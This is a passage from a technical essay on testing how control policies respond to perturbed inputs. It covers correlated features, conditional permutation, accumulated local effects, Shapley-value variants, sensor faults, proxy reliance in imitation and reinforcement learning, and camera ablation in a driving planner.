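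Hooker and Mentch then lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and tried seven correlations from 0 to 0.9 and sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even weak correlation made the pair look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, more data reduced the error, but the pair's average rank stayed at 5 or above, rather than the 4 expected from the coefficients.

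They traced the cause with a simpler case, in which the outcome depends on x₁ alone and x₂ is correlated with x₁ but has no effect. Each tree in a forest divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training points in a box. A box that extends into an empty corner, where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, must get its training points from near the diagonal. In some trees these points come from the high end and in others from the low end, so the forest's prediction in the corner depends on x₂. By contrast, a hundred neural networks trained on such data agreed closely near the diagonal and disagreed more and more away from it.

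Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-input test in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They confirmed the inflated scores for the forest but not for the network, whose average scores at a correlation of 0.9 stayed close to those without correlation. The two teams used different software, which may have produced networks that extrapolate differently.

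An experiment by Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, suggests that average importance scores can hide large errors in individual networks. They drew 200 points close to the line x₁ = x₂, generated outcomes from x₁ + x₂² plus noise, trained a network, and repeated this 100 times. The two inputs should score about the same, roughly 0.29 and 0.30, and on average they did under every method. But scores from shuffling varied far more from network to network than scores from a method that stays near the data, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.19 for the two inputs, against 0.04 and 0.03. In the worst case, Shapley values gave x₁ a score of 0.689 and x₂ a score of 0.005. A tester normally has only one trained policy, so this variation between networks matters more than the average score.

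The tester can also use the same scatter as a warning by sweeping several separately trained policies, since their curves should fan out where the training data didn't determine the response. More simply, Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each curve as a solid line only over the values that are plausible given the other inputs. They used a band of two standard deviations, which they could compute because they had generated the data themselves. They also warn against averaging only the solid parts, because the curves averaged at one end then come from different states than those at the other, and changes caused by x₂ can look like effects of x₁.

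### Permuting within what the other inputs allow

Conditional permutation replaces an input's value only with values that are plausible given the other inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert every input to a normal scale by rank, so that the lowest recorded value becomes a very low score and the median becomes zero. They then fit a regression that predicts the chosen input's score from the scores of the others. The residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one, is the part that the other inputs don't explain. They shuffle the residuals among the recorded states, add them to the predictions, and convert the results back to the original units. Because this conversion also uses ranks, no new value falls outside the recorded range.

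For two gauges on one tank, the predicted left reading is roughly the right gauge's reading. If the right gauge reads 8.00 bar and the shuffle adds a residual of 0.02 bar from another moment, the new left reading is 8.02 bar. The gauges still differ only by amounts that have occurred in operation. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new states follow the original distribution if the converted scores are jointly normal. An on/off compressor signal would not meet that condition.

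The method requires a separate regression for each input and one policy evaluation per state for every shuffle. An older version avoids the regression by sorting states into bins with similar values of the correlated inputs and shuffling only within each bin. Zhu and Apley point out that when there are many correlated inputs, the bins must be wide to contain enough states, and wide bins bring back the extrapolation.

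Zhu and Apley's main objection is that conditional permutation understates importance. Consider a policy with the linear form β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are standard normal inputs with correlation ρ and x₃ is independent. Replacing x₁ with x₁′ changes the output by β₁(x₁′ − x₁). If both values come from the conditional distribution, the expected squared difference between them is twice its variance, so the score is

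2β₁²(1 − ρ²).

As ρ approaches 1 or −1, the score approaches zero whatever the size of β₁, while ordinary permutation still gives 2β₁². The table shows both scores for the policy x₁ + x₂ + 0.2x₃, along with the score from shuffling x₁ and x₂ as a pair.

| Score | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, ordinary permutation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁, conditional permutation | 2 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
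| x₃, either method | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| x₁ and x₂ shuffled as a pair | 4 | 7.6 | 7.96 |

At a correlation of 0.99, conditional permutation ranks x₁ below x₃, although the policy gives x₁ five times the weight. Zhu and Apley consider this at least as serious as extrapolation, particularly if the correlation later breaks. They are arguing for their own measure, but the formula is not in dispute. Hooker and Mentch derived an equivalent one and consider the score's decline expected, because the score measures what an input adds to the information in the others. Borgonovo and colleagues also treat the smaller value as the true one. In their rerun, the true importance of x₁ fell from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when the correlation rose to 0.9, so by their standard even the network's unchanged scores were too high.

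Which definition is right depends on the question. Conditional permutation suits someone deciding whether to buy a second gauge, because it measures what the gauge adds. Dropping the input and retraining measures much the same thing, but with a different policy. Someone testing an existing policy wants to know how far its action moves with the reading, and here Zhu and Apley's objection is correct. Hooker and Mentch note that one could undo the decline by dividing the score by the conditional variance, which is exact for linear models. For a network, this would assume that its response to the small changes in the data continues over larger ones, so the calculation itself would extrapolate.

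### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced a curve that uses only small changes around recorded states. For input j, the accumulated local effect at the value x is

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[ ∂π/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = z ] dz, with z running from the lowest recorded value up to x.

At each value z, the expression in brackets is the action's average slope over states in which the input really is close to z. The integral adds up these slopes to give a curve.

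The tester divides the recorded values of the input into bins with equal numbers of states. For each state, the tester evaluates the policy with the input at the lower edge of its bin and again at the upper edge, leaving every other input as recorded. The tester then averages the differences in the policy's output within each bin, and the running sum of these averages, from the lowest bin to the highest, gives the curve. This takes two evaluations per state, compared with 100 for an ordinary averaged sweep with 100 test values, which sets the input to every test value in every state.

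For the linear policy, the accumulated curve for x₁ has a slope of β₁ at any correlation between x₁ and x₂. Plotting the average action against x₁ in the log would give a slope of β₁ + ρβ₂, because x₂ rises along with x₁. The accumulated curve avoids this error by changing only x₁ within each state and comparing the resulting actions.

This works only if the steps are short. With 1,000 normally distributed states in 20 bins, the middle bins are about 0.13 standard deviations wide, just under the conditional standard deviation at ρ = 0.99. The highest bin runs from 1.6 to about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a state near its lower edge moves by about eleven conditional standard deviations. A tester should split or drop bins this wide.

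The curve is also easy to misread. Suppose a policy outputs x₁·x₂ and the two inputs are almost equal in the data. Sweeping x₁ with x₂ held at 0.5 gives a straight line, but the accumulated curve is x₁²/2, which bends upwards because x₂ is larger in the states on the right of the plot. To check an expected response, the tester should keep the individual differences as well as the curve. Each difference is a tiny sweep around a recorded state, so one with the wrong sign identifies a realistic state in which the policy reacts the wrong way. But the method can't detect a threshold that lies away from all the recorded states.

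Borgonovo and colleagues built two importance scores from the same steps. Despite the correlation, one gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, which agrees with the coefficients. The other was far from the true values. The researchers attribute this to remaining extrapolation, but the score's definition may explain much of the gap. It averages half the squared change across a bin, so with K equal bins between 0 and 1, an input with coefficient β gets β²/(2K²), which depends on the choice of K.

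### Moving inputs together

If several inputs normally move together, the tester can perturb them as a group. To shuffle a group, the tester takes all its values from the same recorded moment. To shift it, the tester moves the first input by a chosen amount and the others by the amounts a regression predicts. In the normal example with ρ = 0.99, shifting the first input by 1 means shifting the second by 0.99. Once the tester has chosen the groups, this remedy takes the least computation, because perturbing a group requires no more evaluations than perturbing a single input.

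Hooker and Mentch call joint removal or shuffling of pairs, followed by retraining, the most reliable check they know for the decline in conditional scores. Without retraining, a shuffled pair in the linear policy scores

2(β₁² + β₂² + 2ρβ₁β₂),

which nobody can work out from the separate scores of x₁ and x₂. When both weights are 1, the score rises with the correlation, as the last row of the table shows. If the weights are 1 and −1, it is only 0.04 at ρ = 0.99, because the two changes cancel. A policy that reacts to the difference between two gauges would therefore look insensitive to both, even though a small fault in either one would move its action. The group score also can't show which member the policy uses.

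Grouping channels does not prevent impossible states if one channel is calculated from another. The four-legged robot that Yu and colleagues studied computes its foot positions from its joint angles, so the tester should change the angles and recalculate the positions with the robot's own formula. For a demand forecast with several steps, the tester should state separate expected responses to a lasting rise and a brief spike, because both can occur.

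### Changing the cause in a simulator

For many systems, the simplest way to keep the inputs consistent is to change the physical variable in a simulator and let the sensor models calculate the readings. The tester starts two copies of the simulator in the same state and changes one thing in the second, for example by opening a valve that draws more air. Both copies run for a few steps with the same prerecorded compressor commands, so any difference between them comes from the valve. The tester then feeds each history of readings to a fresh copy of the policy, including its memory, and compares the two actions.

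An extra draw of 0.02 cubic metres per second for ten seconds lowers the pressure in a tank that would otherwise have stayed at 8 bar. The drop is 0.32 bar by the equation that Bezold and colleagues print, but about 0.04 bar if the flow is measured as free air. The policy should raise the load in both cases, but by very different amounts. The method therefore guarantees that states are reachable in the simulator, but they may not be reachable in the real system if the simulator's physics is wrong. The tester also has to decide whether to include the extra draw in the forecast channel, since a real forecast might miss it.

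Each test needs two simulated runs, which take little compute for a tank but a lot for an airflow. A larger drawback is that several channels change together, so the test can show that the policy responds correctly to demand but not whether it uses the forecast, the pressure or both. To find out, the tester can copy one channel from the second history into the first and evaluate the policy again. This brings back a mixed state, but each value comes from a plausible history and the mismatch is no larger than the difference the valve caused between the two histories.

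### Two versions of the Shapley value

Researchers working on Shapley values have disagreed about the same choice, because these values require an average action when only some inputs are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs from any background state, while the conditional version uses only values compatible with the known inputs.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argued for the conditional version in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. Kernel SHAP, a widely used approximation, treats the inputs as independent, and they warned that this can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. They extended Kernel SHAP to handle dependent inputs and proposed summing the Shapley values over groups of dependent inputs.

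Janzing and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion later that year. They agreed that SHAP's theory is based on conditional averages and that the software approximates these with unconditional ones. But they argued that the theory should use unconditional averages too, so attempts to "improve" the software by bringing its calculations closer to conditional averages are a mistake.

To see what is at stake, take again the function that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, now with a correlation of ρ between the inputs and a mean of zero for both. Under the interventional version, knowing x₂ leaves the expected action at zero, so x₁ receives the full value x₁ and x₂ receives nothing. Under the conditional version, knowing x₂ changes the expected action to ρx₂. Averaging over the two orders gives

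φ₁ = x₁ − ρx₂/2 and φ₂ = ρx₂/2.

In the state x₁ = x₂ = 1 with ρ = 0.99, the conditional scores are 0.505 for x₁ and 0.495 for x₂, although the policy never reads x₂. Janzing and colleagues would call these scores wrong because they credit an input that has no effect, while Aas and colleagues would call the interventional scores wrong because they ignore the dependence between the inputs.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both versions. The conditional version requires another model of how the inputs relate, and the interventional version evaluates the policy on inputs outside the data. The paper also reports disagreement about whether an unused input should receive credit. People looking for indirect influence, such as a protected characteristic acting through a correlated input, think it should, while others consider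 this a paradox.

Borgonovo and colleagues show how badly the interventional version can go wrong. They fitted a regression with interaction terms to house prices, on a scale where the average house is worth about 22.5. For a house worth 8.8, which the model priced at 6.0, the tax rate received a Shapley value of 448. The calculation combined the house's own data with values from other neighbourhoods, and the model predicted a price of −1,000 for one of these combinations. The effects were much smaller for a neural network and a random forest fitted to the same data.

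*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) presents a third version, which uses knowledge of how the inputs affect one another. Setting one input also changes the inputs it affects. For the air tank, setting a higher demand would also lower the expected pressure. An input gets zero credit if it contributes neither directly nor indirectly. This version is the closest to changing the cause in a simulator.

For a policy test, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about what to measure, because reliance is a property of the function, and an input that the policy ignores should score zero. But this doesn't make the scores reliable when the background states produce absurd combinations. A sensible compromise is to use the interventional version with background states close to the one under study, and to say so. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every author name the version used,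 because the two versions answer different questions that look identical in writing. If Bezold and colleagues drew each input of their random background states independently, the two versions coincide for their policy, because no input then carries information about the others. However, the plant may be unable to reach many of those states.

Another option is to avoid evaluating new states. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) describes cohort Shapley, which averages the recorded outputs of states that are similar to the one under study in the inputs treated as known. The method needs only a log of inputs and outputs, but the user must define similarity. Like other analyses of a controller's log, it can mistake correlation for reliance and assign importance to a variable the controller doesn't use.

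### When a sensor fails

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) argues that a model's output may be meaningless when the combination of inputs is impossible. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives the example of a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic. The risk of meaningless output is a good reason to leave out such combinations when explaining a prediction about a real patient. But a controller must act on whatever inputs it receives, and a failed sensor can produce combinations that a healthy plant never would.

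Suppose the two inputs in the calculation with a correlation of 0.99 are gauges on one tank whose pressure varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. A state 7.1 conditional standard deviations out is then one in which a gauge reads 0.1 bar too high. The odds of less than one in a trillion assume that both gauges work. Gauges drift, so such a state may be quite likely over the life of the plant.

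Whether a state counts as reachable therefore depends on which faults the tester includes. To test the policy in normal operation, the tester should leave faults out and use the remedies above. To test how it responds to a sensor failure, the tester should create inconsistent states that follow the patterns of real faults. A stuck gauge repeats one value while everything else changes, a drifting gauge slowly diverges from its neighbours, and a broken wire often gives the lowest or highest possible reading. Shuffling one gauge's readings imitates a gauge that froze earlier. Shuffling a calculated channel, such as the robot's foot positions, doesn't imitate any sensor fault, because a bad joint sensor would corrupt both the angle and the position calculated from it.

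Tests with faults also need their own expected responses. If one gauge is stuck at 8.0 bar and the other has fallen to 7.2, the pressure equation can't give the right load until someone decides which reading the policy should follow. A factory whose machines stop at low pressure might require that the load never fall below the value computed from the lower reading, and accept some wasted electricity when that reading is wrong.

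## When two inputs carry the same information

If two pressure gauges on an air tank agreed throughout training, the training data isn't enough to determine which one the policy will follow when one of them sticks. Testing only in states that occur in normal operation doesn't help, because while the two readings move together, the policy's actions don't show how it would respond if they differed.

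### What training leaves open

Let the policy be a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose x₁ = x₂ in every training state and the correct action equals their common value. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 then gives the correct action in every training state. The table compares four such pairs. Its last column gives w₁² + w₂², the variance of the action when each input has independent noise with variance 1.

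| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Both inputs rise by 1 | Only x₁ rises by 1 | Only x₂ rises by 1 | Variance from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 3 | −2 | 13 |

With weights of 3 and −2, the policy responds too strongly to one gauge and in the wrong direction to the other, yet its training score is perfect. All four policies would still score equally well after a million more records with x₁ = x₂, but a single record with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a correct action of 1 would rule out every pair of weights except (1, 0).

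Without such a record, the training procedure determines the weights. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. Since the inputs are equal, both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.1, training ends at 0.7 and 0.3. Starting weights are usually small, so a pair as extreme as (3, −2) is unlikely in this simple case.

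The units also affect the weights. If the second gauge uses a unit that makes its numbers three times as large, training from zero weights ends at 0.1 for the first gauge and 0.3 for the second. A given pressure change then moves the action nine times as much through the second gauge as through the first. Deep networks don't follow such a simple rule, but a tester should still expect that policies trained from different random seeds can earn equal scores and respond differently when the two inputs disagree.

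### How feedback ties inputs together

Feedback creates links between inputs similar to those from duplicate gauges, but these links are unplanned, whereas duplicate gauges are installed deliberately. An expert's action depends on the current state, which depends on the previous state and action. Many inputs therefore contain some information about what the expert has just done. When conditions change slowly, this information also predicts the expert's next action very well.

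Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds out of every thirty, and a log records the brake ten times a second. A policy that copies the previous action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it stops, so it matches 298 of every 300 records, or 99.3%. A policy that responds to the road but starts and stops braking half a second late is wrong in 10 of the 300 and matches only 96.7%. Behaviour cloning scores policies by how well they match the log, so the copying policy scores higher. But when that policy drives the car itself, it starts with the brake released, keeps copying that action, and never brakes.

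Reinforcement learning discourages this habit of repeating the previous action, because the policy's actions during training determine what happens next, and a car that never brakes earns little reward. In the air tank, the compressor's present load reflects the previous action. A policy trained to imitate an operator's log could learn to repeat that load. If a policy did so while training in a simulator, the pressure would soon drift out of its band and the reward would fall.

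### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns from the full camera image and another from the same image with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driving closely, but only the network with the covered dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

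The car is a thought experiment, but they produced the same fault in five simulated tasks. These were MountainCar (a weak engine must rock a car up a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They recorded expert policies and trained imitators on the recordings. Some imitators also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the game screen. The others received random noise in place of the number, or a screen without the digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

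All the imitators reached almost zero error on expert data held back from training. Those that received the previous action as an input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never did. In Pong, the imitators that saw the digit predicted the expert's moves better than the others but scored lower when they played.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in a realistic driving game. Two imitators used overhead images, and one also received the car's recent path. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts held-out expert actions, so lower is better.

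| Inputs | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The extra input improved the predictions but nearly halved the distance. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. But the spreads are wide, and a path also contains useful information about speed, so this comparison isolates the cause less cleanly than the one with the added digit.

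Statistics on the demonstrations can't identify the irrelevant input. In MountainCar, the two real state variables shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant previous action shared 0.654. A standard remedy is to measure how much information each input adds once the preceding state and action are known. The values then fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the real variables and 0.027 for the irrelevant one. The preceding state and action fully determine the current state, so the current inputs add almost nothing, and a reader of this analysis would wrongly conclude that the expert uses none of them.

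Switching the brake light on and off by hand would show that the light does not affect the expert's braking. This intervention is an input perturbation test applied to the expert instead of the policy, and its result can serve as the policy's expected response.

De Haan and colleagues' own remedy was to train one network while switching off random subsets of its inputs and telling it which were off. They then ran it with different subsets and estimated from the rewards how much each input helped or harmed. Testing every subset would be impractical for Pong, where they had compressed the screen to 30 numbers, which have about a billion subsets. In MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the correct inputs within tens of runs. In Pong and UpNDown, it performed as well as imitators that had never seen the digit.

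The method needs each input to describe one variable. When MountainCar's three inputs were replaced with mixtures of them, the reward fell from −137 to −145. A perturbation test has the same weakness, because changing a mixed input changes several variables at once.

Generative adversarial imitation learning, one of the methods compared, runs the imitator during training and compares whole runs with the expert's, so it can detect a policy that copies its own last action. Adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference to its performance in Hopper, but the method needed about 1,500 runs and never did better than chance in the Atari games.

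Later work has looked for easier ways to supply what the recordings lack. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) only set the starting state of each demonstration at random. They need neither rewards nor an expert who answers questions. A pedestrian's place in the first image depends on the starting state, but the brake light does not, because the driver has not yet responded to that state. Their algorithm hides an input unless some starting variable is statistically linked both to that input and to the expert's actions soon afterwards. They assume, among other things, that irrelevant inputs don't fool the expert, and prove that under their assumptions the algorithm never hides an input the expert uses, though it may keep some useless ones.

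If a cup always stands beside a bowl, a robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether to reach for the cup or for the place next to the bowl. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) found that some robots trained by existing methods focused on the bowl and failed when it was gone. In their method, the teacher puts markers on the relevant objects and describes the task in words while demonstrating it. Robots trained this way succeeded more often than those trained by the alternatives, especially in new situations, and people spent less total time teaching them.

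### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can still learn to rely on a proxy if the link holds throughout training. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in Pong, a video game in which each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues sampled every tenth frame from 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

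A rough calculation suggests that a policy could return most balls by using the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The playing field is about 156 pixels high, so if the ball's height is spread evenly over it, the standard deviation is 45 pixels. At a correlation of 0.996, estimating the ball's height from the opponent's paddle gives a typical error of 45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels. The player's paddle reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre, so it would still hit most balls.

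Delfosse and colleagues noticed the fault because they had built agents whose decisions people can inspect. Each agent turns the screen into a list of objects, computes relations between them, such as distance and speed, and uses a small neural network to choose a move. The researchers then convert the trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about named quantities. In Pong, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle may have been the steadier signal because the ball flickers.

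They then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing as before. Their inspectable agents and ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and a random player averages −20.7. On the normal game, the deep networks averaged 16.4 and the inspectable agents 17.2.

Importance maps had not revealed the problem. They marked the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, as one would expect of a policy that aims the ball past its opponent, and people credited the policy with doing this. The opponent's paddle did matter to the policy, but the maps could not show why.

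### Whether hiding the paddle is a fair test

These networks were never trained on a screen without an opponent, so the collapse may have come from the unfamiliar input rather than from reliance on a proxy.

Despite this objection, the experiment shows that the policies depend on the opponent's paddle. The ball and the opponent's play stayed the same and only the paddle's appearance changed, so a policy that ignored the paddle would have played as before, however strange the screen looked. The objection does apply to the further claim that the policies use the paddle to estimate the ball's height.

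A variant with a partly stationary opponent addresses much of this problem. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that whenever the ball travels towards the player, software overwrites the opponent's height in the console's memory with its previous value. The opponent's paddle stays visible in a normal position but stops tracking the ball. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) report in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that performance also drops in this version.

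The combination of a moving ball and a resting paddle is still unusual. This is unavoidable, because separating two inputs that always agree requires a state in which they disagree. But a tester can predict the direction of the error. With the ball's position and speed held fixed, raising the opponent's paddle by 10 pixels should make a policy that uses it as a proxy move its own paddle up. If the policy were merely confused by the unusual state, there would be no reason to expect it to move up. The decision tree provides similar evidence for the inspectable agents, since it shows which quantity is being compared, but not for the deep networks.

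Delfosse and colleagues also trained new agents with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible, and averaged 17.5 on the normal game. This shows that an agent can play Pong well without seeing the opponent. It doesn't explain why the original policies failed, because the new agents learned different policies.

The same ambiguity can cause errors in an analyst's own tools. Dillies and colleagues wrote a program that infers a game's rules from recorded play. In Pong, it wrongly inferred that the ball's vertical speed determined the opponent's movement, because the two matched in the vast majority of steps and the true rule was more complicated. One remedy they propose is to change the ball's speed and see whether the opponent's movement changes directly.

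### Simpler games, lower scores

Blüml and colleagues extended this approach to other Atari games. Their HackAtari software offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and most of them make the game easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a motorway, the cars stand still. In one version of Frostbite, the ice blocks that the player must jump across line up and stop drifting. When a variation makes the game easier, added difficulty can't explain a lower score.

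To check that the variations really were easier, they recruited about 130 people, each of whom practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. The measure of change was

[(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the player's score, R is a random player's score, and the primes mark the modified game. A value of −100% means that the player is no better than random. People improved in 13 of the 15 games, slipped slightly in Bank Heist and did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

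The trained policies mostly performed worse. Even IMPALA, which held up best among the algorithms using screen images, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Its average score on a larger set of modified games was still higher than that of human experts, so the drop would not have been visible from its absolute score alone.

Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image were not affected by colour changes, which suggests that image processing causes some of the failures. But most changes to the gameplay still reduced their performance. The decision-tree agents did best, and their performance fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

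Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning consistently produces shortcuts. Their results are strong evidence that the policies are brittle, but a lower score alone doesn't show that a policy used a shortcut. A policy trained only among moving cars never had to learn how to act around stationary ones, so it may fail there even if it used no proxy. People, by contrast, have a lifetime's experience of stationary cars. To demonstrate a proxy, the tester has to identify the input and the variable it stands in for, then show that the policy's actions follow the input rather than the variable when the two no longer match. The Pong experiments come much closer to showing this than the average scores do.

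### Redundancy and proxies

Whether relying on one of two linked inputs is a fault depends on what links them and whether that could change while the controller is in use.

| Linked quantities | What links them | When the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Two gauges on one tank | The tank has a single pressure | A gauge fails |
| A robot's joint angles and the foot positions computed from them | Geometry | Never, if the calculation is correct |
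| Time of day and demand for air | The factory's working hours | A public holiday |
| The opponent's paddle and the ball | The opponent's program | A different opponent |
| The brake light and the need to brake | A driver who brakes when necessary | As soon as the policy drives |

The two gauges are redundant because they report the same physical variable. While both work, it doesn't matter which one the policy uses, as long as the weights are moderate. With weights of 3 and −2, ordinary gauge noise causes about 3.6 times as much scatter in the action as it would with a single gauge, and a 0.1 bar fault in the first gauge changes the action as much as a real pressure change of 0.3 bar.

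The clock, the opponent's paddle and the brake light are proxies for the variables that matter. The harm in relying on them depends on where the policy will run. A Pong policy that will only face the standard opponent can follow that opponent's paddle without harm. Relying on the brake light is far worse, because the expert's good driving kept the light correlated with the need to brake, and the policy replaces the expert as soon as it is deployed.

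Redundant inputs and proxies also need different treatment in training. For two gauges, the engineer can add independent noise of variance σ² to each reading, which adds (w₁² + w₂²)σ² to the average squared error. If the weights add up to 1, this penalty is smallest when they are equal. Equal weights also halve the effect of a fault in either gauge. The policy should ignore a proxy altogether, so the engineer should instead vary the proxy independently of the variable that matters, for example by training against opponents that don't track the ball.

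### Removing an input and retraining

To find out whether an input matters, engineers often delete it, retrain the policy and compare the scores. In the weight example, deleting x₂ and retraining gives w₁ = 1 and a perfect score, while deleting x₁ gives w₂ = 1 and the same score. These results would be the same whether the original weights were (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2), so they can't show which weights the original policy had. As with the sensors of the four-legged robot, retraining tests only whether the remaining inputs are enough for the task.

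Even the conclusion that a controller doesn't need an input holds only for the training conditions. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version of Pong that always unfolded the same way and displayed a frame counter. One agent saw only the counter. It learned to win by making the right move at the right time, but it failed when the game began from a new position. The agent didn't need to see the ball to win the training games, but this doesn't mean that a Pong player never needs to see it.

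They ran a similar experiment in small mazes, where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door to reach its goal. In training, a red door was always at the north end of a wall, a green one in the centre and a blue one at the south end, so the agent could find its way using either colour or position. In the test mazes, every door was grey. Regret in the table is the reward an agent missed, on a scale where 1 is the most it could miss. For the grey mazes, regret is measured against an agent trained in them.

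| What the agent could see | Regret in training | Regret in grey mazes | Part removed by retraining only the decision stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.647 |
| Position only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Colour only | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.230 |

Hiding either clue barely affected training, so a retraining test would have suggested that neither was necessary. Yet the agent that saw both clues failed almost completely when the colour changed, even though the door's position was still visible.

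For the last column, Hüyük and colleagues split each network into a first stage, which extracts features from the image, and a decision stage, which chooses the action. They retrained only the decision stage on the grey mazes. For the agent that had seen both clues, this removed most of the regret on average, though the results varied widely between runs. Hüyük and colleagues infer that this agent's first stage had extracted the necessary information along with irrelevant colour. This fits two explanations: the original decision stage may have used colour as a proxy, or the unfamiliar grey may have disrupted it. To tell them apart, one could put a red door in the south position and see whether the agent heads north.

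If retraining without a suspected proxy has no drawback, as in Pong, the engineer can use the new policy without establishing how much the old one relied on the proxy. But the new policy needs its own perturbation test, because it may have found another shortcut. When Hüyük and colleagues made the first stage of the maze agent smaller to stop it from passing on irrelevant details, the part of the regret due to the decision stage fell. But the smaller first stage relied on the door's colour instead of its position, and the agent's total regret in the grey mazes did not fall.

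## Replacing whole sensors, memory and feedback

A driving planner can often learn the car's speed from two sources, the speedometer and the way the scene shifts between camera images. To find out which one it follows, a tester can replace everything a sensor sends, for example with blank images, random noise or a recording from another day. Sweeping pixel values one at a time wouldn't work for the cameras, because one pixel means little on its own.

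The replacement determines what the test measures. Blank images remove the road, the traffic and the weather all at once, and the planner may have to extrapolate because it never saw such inputs in training. Pictures of the same street on another day keep the road and remove only the current traffic.

### A planner without its cameras

The best-known test of this kind is in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023). It used VAD, a trained planner that outputs the car's path for the next three seconds. VAD receives images from cameras all round the car, a driving command such as "turn left", and data on the car's own motion, including its speed. Li and colleagues ran VAD in open loop on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and measured how far its planned paths were from the path the human driver took.

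| Change to the input | Average error (m) | Plans that hit another road user (%) | Plans that hit a kerb (%) | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 | 45.5 |
| Speed × 0.5 | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 45.5 |
| Speed × 1.5 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 | 45.5 |

With blank images, the part of VAD that detects objects stopped working altogether, yet the average error rose by only 9 centimetres.

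These errors measure how far a plan is from the human's path, not how far the plan moved. A plan 0.37 metres to the left of the human's path could have moved to 0.46 metres on the right, a shift of 0.83 metres. Blanking the images therefore moved the plans by between 0.09 and 0.83 metres on average. Setting the speed to zero moved them by at least 5.79 metres on average, about seven times the largest possible shift from blanking the images.

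The average also hides the scenes in which the cameras mattered. With blank images, about 60% more plans hit another road user and 50% more hit a kerb. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in the error measure with another planner, SparseDrive. In some frames, a road user that could not physically affect the car shifted the plan as much as one that could. Removing all the irrelevant road users still changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres.

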